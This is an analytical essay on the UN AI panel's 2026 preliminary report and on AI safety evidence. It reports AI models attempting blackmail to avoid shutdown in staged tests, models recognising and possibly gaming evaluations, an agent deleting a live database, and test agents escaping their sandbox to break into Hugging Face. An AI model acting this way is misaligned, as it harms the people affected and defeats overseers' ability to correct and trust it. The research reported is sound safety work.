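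A table in the UN panel's July report rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for an open-weight model and as the highest available, "but currently insufficient", for a closed model.

The same report lists substantial benefits of openness. Training a large model is expensive, and an open one lets others build on that work without paying for it again or repeating the environmental damage. Developers in poorer countries have adapted open models to predict crop yields and to read medical images where patients receive care. Outsiders can inspect the models, and hospitals or governments can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Nobody can take an open model back, which creates the main danger but also means the producer can't cut off a country that depends on it.

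The case for openness is strong for models too weak to cause serious harm, but it gets harder to make as open models improve. Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an ability that a company guards today may soon be available without safeguards. One common test is marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger from models and tools that people already have. This test is sensible for a single release, but many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

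Developers therefore have to do most of their safety work before release. Data filtering is the most promising of the five defences here because its effects stay with the model when people download it. Developers can also test their own model by attacking it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned versions for harmful use and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability.

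### Cybercrime and restricted release

Rokach's warning about cybercrime already had good support when he gave it. A month earlier, Bengio and colleagues had found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their attacks. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to people with little skill. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, leaving people to make only the critical decisions. (AI agents have since broken into real systems with no criminal directing them, which is a problem of control and not of misuse.)

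It is less clear how much AI has added to the total harm. Attacks have increased, but better detection may explain part of the rise. AI has mostly made familiar kinds of attack faster or larger, and defenders use the same AI abilities to find and fix flaws.

The strongest evidence that the danger is growing comes from Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws. In the weeks after its preview in April 2026, advanced models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The United Nations report describes one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a widely used video program, in code that automated tests had run five million times. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026 with the help of such models.

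Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could fix flaws first. In June it released the same underlying model in two forms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The public received Fable 5, with cybersecurity blocked, while a new version of Mythos came without some of the safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that both returned in July with a new filter, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

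Mozilla's numbers suggest that the ability was real, although a company can benefit from describing its product as too powerful to release. The decision also supports Rokach's view of guardrails, since Anthropic would have had less reason to restrict access if it could rely on filters alone. Filters fall short partly because they usually can't verify who sent a request. A thief and a security tester hired by a bank might both ask for a program that exploits the same flaw. Anthropic says Fable 5 will block such work until the company has better ways to limit access to people it can trust, but it aims to allow debugging and fixing known flaws.

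Restricted release deals with this problem by vetting users. But it leaves defenders outside the chosen group without the best tools, which the panel sees as a particular concern for developing economies. It also only delays misuse, because other developers may release systems with similar abilities and fewer restrictions.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The evidence on terrorism is harder to judge, especially for biological weapons. Rokach wrote in The Jerusalem Post that leading models have matched or outperformed human experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. Anthropic says its own assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere. Those are good reasons for strict filters, but making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The panel concludes that AI is lowering the expertise people need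 to develop and use bioengineered agents, but it can't yet say with confidence how large the risk from non-state groups is.

The panel can keep studying that question, but its non-military mandate excludes chemical and biological misuse in the military domain, such as a state's military weapons programme. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes, and warns that access to the raw abilities of frontier models could speed them up. The line between military and non-military misuse will be hard to draw, since the same model could help a state or a terrorist group, and a state could pass what it learns to terrorists.

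## Blackmail tests and whether a model behaves as designed

The blackmail tests that Rokach cited in April date from 2025, and the models in them are now several generations old. Anthropic set up a fictional company in which an AI model could read and send email. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's first description of the result, that Claude Opus 4 would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer" by threatening to reveal the affair. In one version of the test, it attempted blackmail 96% of the time.

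Anthropic went on to test 16 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the company's follow-up study, reports that models from across the industry sometimes behaved in similar ways. Anthropic's tests also include scenarios in which the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because each one gives the model an obvious and tempting chance to misbehave.

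Kutasov and colleagues print some of what the models wrote before they acted. In one version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, and new leaders with other priorities had ordered the system wiped. A model that chose blackmail wrote that it could not serve its goal once the company had decommissioned it. It called the threat "an ethical gray area", noted that the stakes were high, and went ahead. This kind of failure differs from a wrong drug dose, which is a factual error, because the model had written down an objection to its action before taking it.

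### A staged scene

The scene was contrived, and in the same transcripts the model had few options. A colleague had already tried and failed to talk the leadership out of the decision, the chief executive had approved the wipe, and the model had no tools except email. The engineer's secret was in the inbox. Few real offices would combine all of this, so the 96% can't be an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

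A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail tests was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results vivid enough to reach people who had never thought about the risk (quoted in Willison, 2026). This purpose limits what the results show, since a test built to be vivid will usually be a poor measure of how often the behavior occurs.

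A better defence is that a contrived case can show that a failure is possible, even if it can't show how common it is. Testers often contrive cases, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did for ChatGPT Health. Whether a failure is possible matters a lot for Rokach's first aim, that AI should operate according to its design. Anthropic did not design Claude to blackmail people. If training had given the model a firm rule against blackmail, the rule should have held in a far-fetched scene as well as a likely one.

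A second objection is that the model was playing a part. The scenario had an affair, a secret and a looming shutdown, like a thriller, and a model trained to continue text may simply have continued the story. Kutasov and colleagues largely accept this. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AI characters behave in such stories, many of which come from science fiction. They tested the idea by changing the AI's name in the research-sabotage scene. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had another name, though the rate was still quite high when it was named Claude.

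The behaviour is unsafe even if they are right and the model had no lasting wish to survive, though that should make the result less eerie. An agent with a real email account that slips into the role of a blackmailer will send the same email as one that intends blackmail, with the same risk to the engineer's marriage.

### Why training does not install a rule

Ordinary software does what its code specifies, even when the code has bugs. A developer who wants a program to refuse payments above $10,000 can write that limit into the code and check it later. A language model has no such line to edit because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that are adjusted during training, and developers can influence them only indirectly.

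Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting well requires some model of the people and characters in those documents, including their aims and personalities. In post-training, developers present conversations between a user and an assistant and adjust the model to make answers they like more probable and answers they dislike less probable. Developers reward individual examples, and more than one rule will fit any set of examples.

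If every safety example in training is a chat in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines, a model could learn the rule the developer wanted, "do no harm", or the rule "decline when a user asks for something harmful". Both rules produce the same answers on every example, so the training scores would be the same. The rules lead to different behavior only in a new situation, such as an inbox where the model produces a harmful idea that no user asked for.

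Something close to this seems to have happened with Claude 4. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had accidentally rewarded behaviour like blackmail, or whether the behaviour had spread from another part of training. They now mostly blame a gap in the safety training, which at the time was nearly all chat and had no examples of the model working as an agent with tools. That had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat. In situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training.

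Training can also teach a model things its developers didn't intend. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks. The model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Training a model to give wrong answers to medical questions can have a similar effect. In their explanation, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is more likely to be malicious than the average programmer, so the training makes a malicious character more probable in all conversations, not only those about code.

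A variation on the experiment supports them. If the prompts in training openly ask for insecure code, the model learns to write the same bad code but doesn't become broadly malicious. The code is essentially identical in both cases and only the context differs, so a developer who checked the code alone couldn't predict which model was dangerous. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers, and they leave open whether some models might have aims that don't belong to the character.

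So "according to its design" means something weaker for a language model than for a payment system. Anthropic has a written design of sorts, called Claude's constitution, which states how the model should act and why. Training pushes the model towards acting that way, but the company has to test the model to find out how closely it does.

### Teaching the reasons

Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to temptation in 22% of runs, averaged over the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenes. In Anthropic's first attempt to fix this, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted, but this barely helped. They got much better results when the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, and then found that the transcripts didn't need to include temptation scenes.

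| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour across the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Assistant resists a similar temptation | about 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant resists and explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

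The last row is surprising. In those conversations the user has the dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the model only gives advice. It has no inbox or tools and faces no threat of shutdown. Training on this advice still carried over to scenes that had all three, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The quality of the example answers made a large difference. Claude wrote them and then rewrote each one to fit the constitution more closely, and without the rewriting the rate was 19%.

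In separate experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though most of the stories were unrelated to blackmail. That fits the idea that the original misbehaviour came partly from fiction. The improvement persisted through further reward-based training.

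Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly on temptation scenes and reached a blackmail rate near zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training, scored 0% on the same group of tests. But Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A developer who trains on a test can therefore make it useless as a warning without removing much of the danger. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods for auditing a model can't yet rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic.

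Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two statements are compatible. Going from giving advice to handling an inbox is a large step by the standards of earlier training, but a model in daily use meets a far wider range of situations than three honeypots and an audit. The May results come from controlled experiments, mostly on small and medium-sized models that were already old. Lindsey's verdict is a general judgement, but his team had spent much of 2026 investigating misbehaviour by current models, so it should probably count for more on whether the problem is solved.

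### When the model recognises the test

Any test of this kind rests on the assumption that the model behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere. Rokach questioned that assumption in his April article, and there is now some reason to doubt it.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by showing a model transcripts from tests and from real use and asking it which are tests. They report a score called AUROC, which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect classification scores 1. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, using nine models and 1,000 transcripts. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which the model worked as an agent.

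The newer benchmark, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. Scores ran from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Its transcripts and questions differ from those used in 2025, so comparing the top scores on the two benchmarks doesn't show how much models improved in a year. But within the new benchmark, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older ones.

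These scores are best read as an upper limit, because the researchers asked each model directly, using the questions that worked best for it. A model that can spot a test when asked may never raise the possibility unprompted. Every model also judged real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more realistic than those written by other models, so part of the models' apparent ability to spot tests could be a reaction to another model's prose style.

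Evaluation awareness can make a test understate or overstate how often a model misbehaves. If a hypothetical model blackmails in 20% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does, and it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate of 2%, a tenth of the real one. A second model might treat any scene it recognises as staged as fiction and play the villain half the time, but never misbehave in real use. If it also recognises nine tests in ten, it will score 45%, although its real rate is zero. Li and colleagues mention both possibilities, and the second is close to the role-playing objection to the 2025 result. Testers can't tell which way to correct the measured rate unless they know how a model behaves when it suspects a test.

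To check whether a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers can find patterns in its internal activity that go with recognising a test and turn them down. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose remarks about being in a test had risen from 20% to 80% over its training, by Anthropic's count. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that measured misbehaviour was 0% before Anthropic did this and about 8% afterwards. The 8% is not the true rate either, because the recognition was only partly suppressed and tampering with a model's internals can have other effects. But the increase means that the 0% score depended partly on the model recognising the test.

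A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so searching that reasoning for remarks about tests isn't enough. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built to catch such cases. One copy of a language model translates the model's internal activity into a sentence, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that sentence alone. If the reconstruction is good, the sentence must have captured real information about the activity. Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found signs that the model sometimes recognised tests without saying so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports such signs in 26% of transcripts from a well-known coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations.

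The tool's sentences need some caution. Dubach notes that its developers started it off with text in which another Claude model imagined what a model's thoughts would sound like, so the inner-voice tone comes partly from that text. Another commentary, *Anthropic Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs)* (2026), reports that Claude declined to blackmail the engineer only after inferring that the scene was a test. That would cast doubt on the 0% scores, but the order of events doesn't prove that the inference caused the refusal.

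However, a high score for detecting tests doesn't by itself mean that a model is gaming them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on what they do. It also cites a study that treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. But a model that doesn't mention being tested may still behave differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of annotation to their code more often in tests than in real use. When they removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning, a gap of 7 percentage points remained. In a smaller model the gap was 65 points.

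Newer systems will probably make this harder. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through written reasoning than a predecessor. The blackmail test is also well known, so the training data of any model trained since Anthropic published the scenario may include many accounts of the engineer and the affair. Kutasov and colleagues deliberately used models whose pre-training had finished before then. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

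### Will AI "inevitably" manipulate people?

Rokach went beyond the experimental results when he wrote in The Jerusalem Post that as AI systems develop self-preservation to complete their tasks, they will "inevitably learn to manipulate humans to maintain their power".

The first half of that sentence has support, since one model's stated reason for avoiding the wipe was to go on serving American interests. AI safety researchers have long argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running, so a capable planner has a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. On this argument, an assigned task is enough to create that reason, which explains how Rokach can say in the same article that AI has no consciousness or internal drive.

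The second half is his inference. In the tests, models manipulated one fictional person, using material the experimenters had supplied, to avoid deletion. The models had no power beyond an email account. The experiment triggered something already present from training rather than teaching them to manipulate. "Inevitably" follows only if future systems pursue their tasks without accepting that people may stop them, manipulation looks like the best way to continue, and no training changes this.

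*Teaching Claude Why* gives a direct counterexample to the last assumption. After the advice training, a model in the same scene considered blackmail, rejected it, and concluded that it should comply because the company's leaders had the right to change direction. It still had the goal of serving American interests. Apparently, a system can have a goal, notice that shutdown would defeat that goal, and still accept the shutdown. The model might behave differently in another run, and it may have recognised the test. But a claim that something will "inevitably" happen needs much stronger evidence than a claim that it will "possibly" happen, and the evidence that training makes a large difference counts against inevitability.

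Rokach would have a stronger case if he made a claim about risk. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, a co-author of the May study, holds something like that view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), posted under the name evhub, he called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about later ones. Models have since misbehaved outside the laboratory, which gives that worry some support, though the misbehaviour doesn't closely match Rokach's prediction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces incidents involving its models to poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It doesn't list self-preservation, but a model that will do harm to finish a task would have a reason to resist a shutdown if it noticed that the shutdown would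 leave the task unfinished.

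## The panel's first report, July 2026

Rokach told JNS that his aims were AI that operates as designed and a system for controlling it. The panel's Preliminary Report of 1 July 2026 covers both in similar words. The panel calls checking "whether AI systems function as intended" an open challenge, and says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

The resemblance doesn't show that Rokach wrote those passages, since many AI safety researchers would agree with both statements.

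### How 40 people wrote it

The members had about three months between their first meeting and publication. They held one three-day plenary in person and more than 60 meetings online. According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa said at the launch that they wrote the text in about a month and a half and that its figures stop in May. They divided the subject into seven domains, and Rokach's concerns come up in at least three of them: the science of AI, security, and management and reliability. The others include economics, human rights and child safety.

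Members ranked the working groups they wanted to join. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, met weekly to settle urgent questions, as Bengio explained in the session recorded by UN Transcripts. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as UNESCO.

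The chapters are unsigned, and the members describe the text as a "broad consensus" that does not commit any of them to every point. People outside the panel therefore cannot tell whether Rokach wrote a given passage on control, or assume that he agrees with it.

There appears to be no public account of his part in drafting the report. Reuters' story on the launch, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, doesn't mention him, although the Post's magazine had published his article in April.

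### Who tests the models, and what they test

The panel finds that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. Government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some companies have begun to hold back models that exceed a certain level of risk, but each company sets that level itself and nobody outside verifies it. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess.

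This complicates Rokach's first aim. If a company writes the design, the test and the pass mark, it can interpret "operates according to its design" to suit itself. Even an honest company will mostly test for the failures it has thought of.

The panel also says that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including the model, its tools, its surroundings and its users. It cites *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which recounts how a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Testing the same model in a plain chat window could not have produced this failure, because the model would have had no database to delete.

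Testing the whole system takes a lot of resources, because a model may run in thousands of products with different tools and permissions. Rabanser and colleagues used only one set-up for each of their two benchmarks, with no real users, and warn that other set-ups could give quite different results.

### Human oversight as a measurable requirement

The panel's most useful finding for a control system may be that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement. Rules may require a person to supervise an AI agent without specifying how quickly that person must be able to step in, how much of the agent's work they must be able to undo, or who is responsible for the result.

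The panel gives no example of a measurable requirement, but one is easy to invent. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to renew prescriptions, and it sends 20 orders a minute to a pharmacy. The hospital could require that staff stop the agent within 30 seconds of a fault, and that they be able to cancel 98% of its orders before the drug reaches a patient. The expected number of orders that go out during a fault and can't be cancelled is:

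orders per minute × minutes until someone stops the agent × share that nobody can cancel

If staff take three minutes, this comes to 20 × 3 × 0.02, or 1.2 orders. At 30 seconds it falls to 0.2. The time has to include the delay before staff notice the fault, because noticing a problem usually takes longer than pressing a button. The hospital would also need stricter rules for the most dangerous orders, since one lethal dose is worse than 50 duplicate packs of vitamins.

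The pharmacist's approval would also need testing. The hospital could slip known errors into the queue and count how many the pharmacist rejects. Someone who approves hundreds of correct orders a day may stop reading them closely. The panel warns that adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. It would rather use people where uncertainty is high, where context or ethical judgement matters, and where no automatic check exists.

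These numbers would be harder to set for agents that direct other agents, since stopping one might leave the rest running. The panel says that tests of single agents can't detect the risks that arise when several interact. Its evidence on control is also weak in places. It supports its claim that methods of keeping control remain underdeveloped with a 2015 paper on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. The claim is very probably still true, but a paper that old can't establish it.

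### Better tests, inspection and monitoring

The panel reviews several ways to improve the evidence, including replacing fixed tests with dynamic ones. A fixed test loses its value if the answers get into a model's training data, or if models become too good at it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, which leaves little room to distinguish between strong models. In a dynamic test, an agent works in a realistic environment and testers judge what it does. Testers can change the environment each time, so memorised answers help less. These environments cost more to build than fixed tests, and the panel says few organisations have invested enough in them.

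Another approach is to inspect how a model reaches its answers. Evaluators can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but this helps only if the reasoning is legible and faithful to what the model computes. They can also train a classifier on the model's internal activity to judge, for example, whether the model is being honest. This method could make society less dependent on developers' goodwill, but outside evaluators can see a closed model's internal activity only if the company permits it or the law compels access.

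Monitoring after release covers real users and tasks, which no laboratory test fully reproduces. Developers can publish anonymised patterns of use, and users can report what happened to them. Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain incident databases.

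A database of incidents can reveal unexpected kinds of failure, but it can't give a failure rate by itself. Fifty medication errors would be alarming in 10,000 consultations but much less so in ten million. The developer usually has the number of consultations, but may not for open-weight models. The panel notes that no common standard exists for analysing usage while protecting privacy.

Monitoring also catches many failures only after someone has been harmed. It serves Rokach's second aim best when combined with a way to stop the system quickly and a duty to fix the cause.

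### Consistency and average accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that average accuracy, the figure most benchmarks report, leaves out much of what people need from an agent. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times, and both succeed in 80% of attempts. The first always completes eight tasks and always fails the other two, while the second succeeds 80% of the time on every task. A company could give its staff the two tasks the first agent always fails, but staff would have to check all of the second agent's work because any attempt might fail.

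The researchers measure this difference with a score they call outcome consistency. If *p* is an agent's success rate on one task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first agent in the example scores 1 overall, and the second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. If someone picks a task at random and runs it five times, the first agent has an 80% chance of succeeding every time, and the second about 33%.

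An agent that fails at everything also gets a perfect consistency score, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One had 165 tasks that involved browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other simulated an airline's customer service, with refunds and changed bookings. It originally had 50 tasks, but the team used only 26 because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The team ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose and changed the format of data.

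Over the two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and barely on the broader tasks. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

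Recent models estimated their own chances of success more accurately on average, but they were not reliably better at identifying which answers were wrong. The newest models also broke the airline's rules less often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

Two benchmarks are a narrow base for a claim about agents in general. Another language model judged the safety violations, and it could make mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since the study. The distinction between consistency and accuracy still holds, and it would give Rokach's first aim a numerical target. An organisation could require a minimum consistency before it lets an agent act alone. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

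They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They calculate it separately, using how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that, for systems that act on the outside world, evaluators should also assess recoverability (roughly, whether the system can return to a safe state after a failure) and governability (roughly, whether people can direct it). Both are close to what Rokach means by control.

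None of these scores would rule out misalignment. A model that blackmailed the engineer in every run, for example, would score highly on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments need evidence to make good rules, but if they wait for it, the rules may come too late. The panel calls this the evidence dilemma. At the launch, Bengio gave the example of jobs. A study of AI's effect on employment takes a year or two, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. The forecasts governments might use instead differ. He said AI progress could slow down soon or speed up as AI does more of the research, and that decisions should work in either case.

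The dilemma applies to some rules more than others. A duty to report serious incidents produces some of the missing evidence, and a government can easily drop it later. Giving independent evaluators access to models has a similar advantage. A ban on a type of agent is harder to justify early, because if the danger turns out to be small, people will have lost a useful technology for little gain in safety.

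The panel acknowledges that it knows little about which rules work. It counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and finds that they rarely measure real-world effects. Some measure nothing, and others measure only inputs. The panel can therefore give Rokach a list of controls but can't tell him which ones prevent harm. It plans a thematic brief on the question. It also says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about AI's effects on productivity, jobs and society as a whole.

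The panel is not supposed to recommend policy, but it comes close to doing so when it writes that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. Saying that legal incentives are needed seems little different from recommending them. At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release, and the co-chairs replied that recommendations were not its job.

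### Does the report hide the people who build AI?

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", comparing it with earlier definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but the OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored "designed" in 2024. The panel's definition omits it and doesn't mention objectives.

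Salvaggio thinks that this wording makes AI seem to come from nowhere, and that governments will carry the omission into their policies. He connects the omission to Bengio's warnings about extreme risks, which he says draw attention to what a system can do and away from the people who built it that way.

He is right about the definition, and some other passages support him. For example, the panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users, wording that leaves out the companies that trained them and decided to release them.

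But the title of his article goes too far. The panel writes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". It calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and says that Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows that developers play a decisive role. Salvaggio himself approves of a passage that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, though he thinks the rest of the report undermines it. At the launch, Bengio said that AI is "not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under rules and incentives they can change.

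There is also a case for leaving "human-defined objectives" out of a definition. Nobody at Anthropic gave Claude the objective of blackmailing an engineer, and a definition limited to objectives that people chose would describe that failure badly. The company is still responsible for how it trained the model, and a law can define AI in one article and assign duties to developers in another, as the EU's does. Rokach's phrase "according to its design" at least implies that somebody designed the system, but the best wording would mention both the designers and the possibility that the system won't do what they designed it to do.

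### The dialogue in Geneva

The panel presented its findings to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, as IISD (2026) reported. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026).

Governments seem to have welcomed the report as a common starting point. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) wrote in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) that the dialogue would have to rest on a credible, independent scientific baseline. That supports having a scientific panel but doesn't commit the EU to any particular finding.

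Control of AI seems to have been less prominent than unequal access to it. The recurring themes that CADE lists from the co-chairs' summary are the divide between countries, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and children, and international cooperation. The list is not exhaustive, but it is much closer to Rokach's worry about small countries than to his two safety aims. At the launch, Ressa named three headlines: the pace of AI, the concentration of power, and the lack of any guarantee of control. According to eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade, Guterres's takeaways included the first two. His third was the persuasive falsehoods and deception that AI makes possible, instead of control.

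This emphasis is understandable. Before the meeting, Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of the dialogue's co-chairs, said that some countries still struggle with connectivity and public infrastructure. The other co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said that developing countries fear they may never catch up, Kawamori reported in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. A government whose schools lack reliable internet has more immediate problems than how to stop an autonomous agent, even if it will one day depend on such agents.

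Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) counts the dialogue as one of several AI meetings held in about six weeks that summer, including a G7 summit in France where the heads of AI companies joined the leaders at the table. Those companies make most of the testing and release decisions that the panel describes. The next dialogue is in New York in May 2027, when governments will have the panel's first full annual report, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

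## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the panel's brief on human control

In engineering, a control system has four parts: a specification, a sensor, a comparison and a means of correction. With central heating, the specification is the temperature that someone sets, say 20°C, and the sensor is a thermometer. The thermostat compares the two and switches on the boiler when the room is too cold. The cycle then repeats. If one part fails, the others can't make up for it. For example, if the thermometer reads five degrees low, the house will overheat even though the boiler works.

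Each of these parts has a counterpart in the kind of control system Rokach wants for AI. For an AI agent, the specification is whatever separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, including the user's instructions, the agent's permissions and, during training, the scoring rule used for rewards. The sensors are records of the agent's commands, network traffic and written reasoning. A person or another AI model compares those records with the specification. Correction can mean pausing the agent, cancelling its passwords, undoing its changes or retraining the model.

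The analogy has an important limit, because a capable agent, unlike a cold room, may be able to study the thermostat and tamper with the thermometer.

Developers also use barriers, such as a sandbox, an isolated computer where an agent can run code without reaching anything else. A barrier limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't show when it has failed. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after agents broke out of tests that summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

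### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, each published a detailed account on 26 August. OpenAI's is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR's is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

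The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may have no solution. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. They could all still reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages.

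On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages on Artifactory for other agents. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, estimates that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of it.

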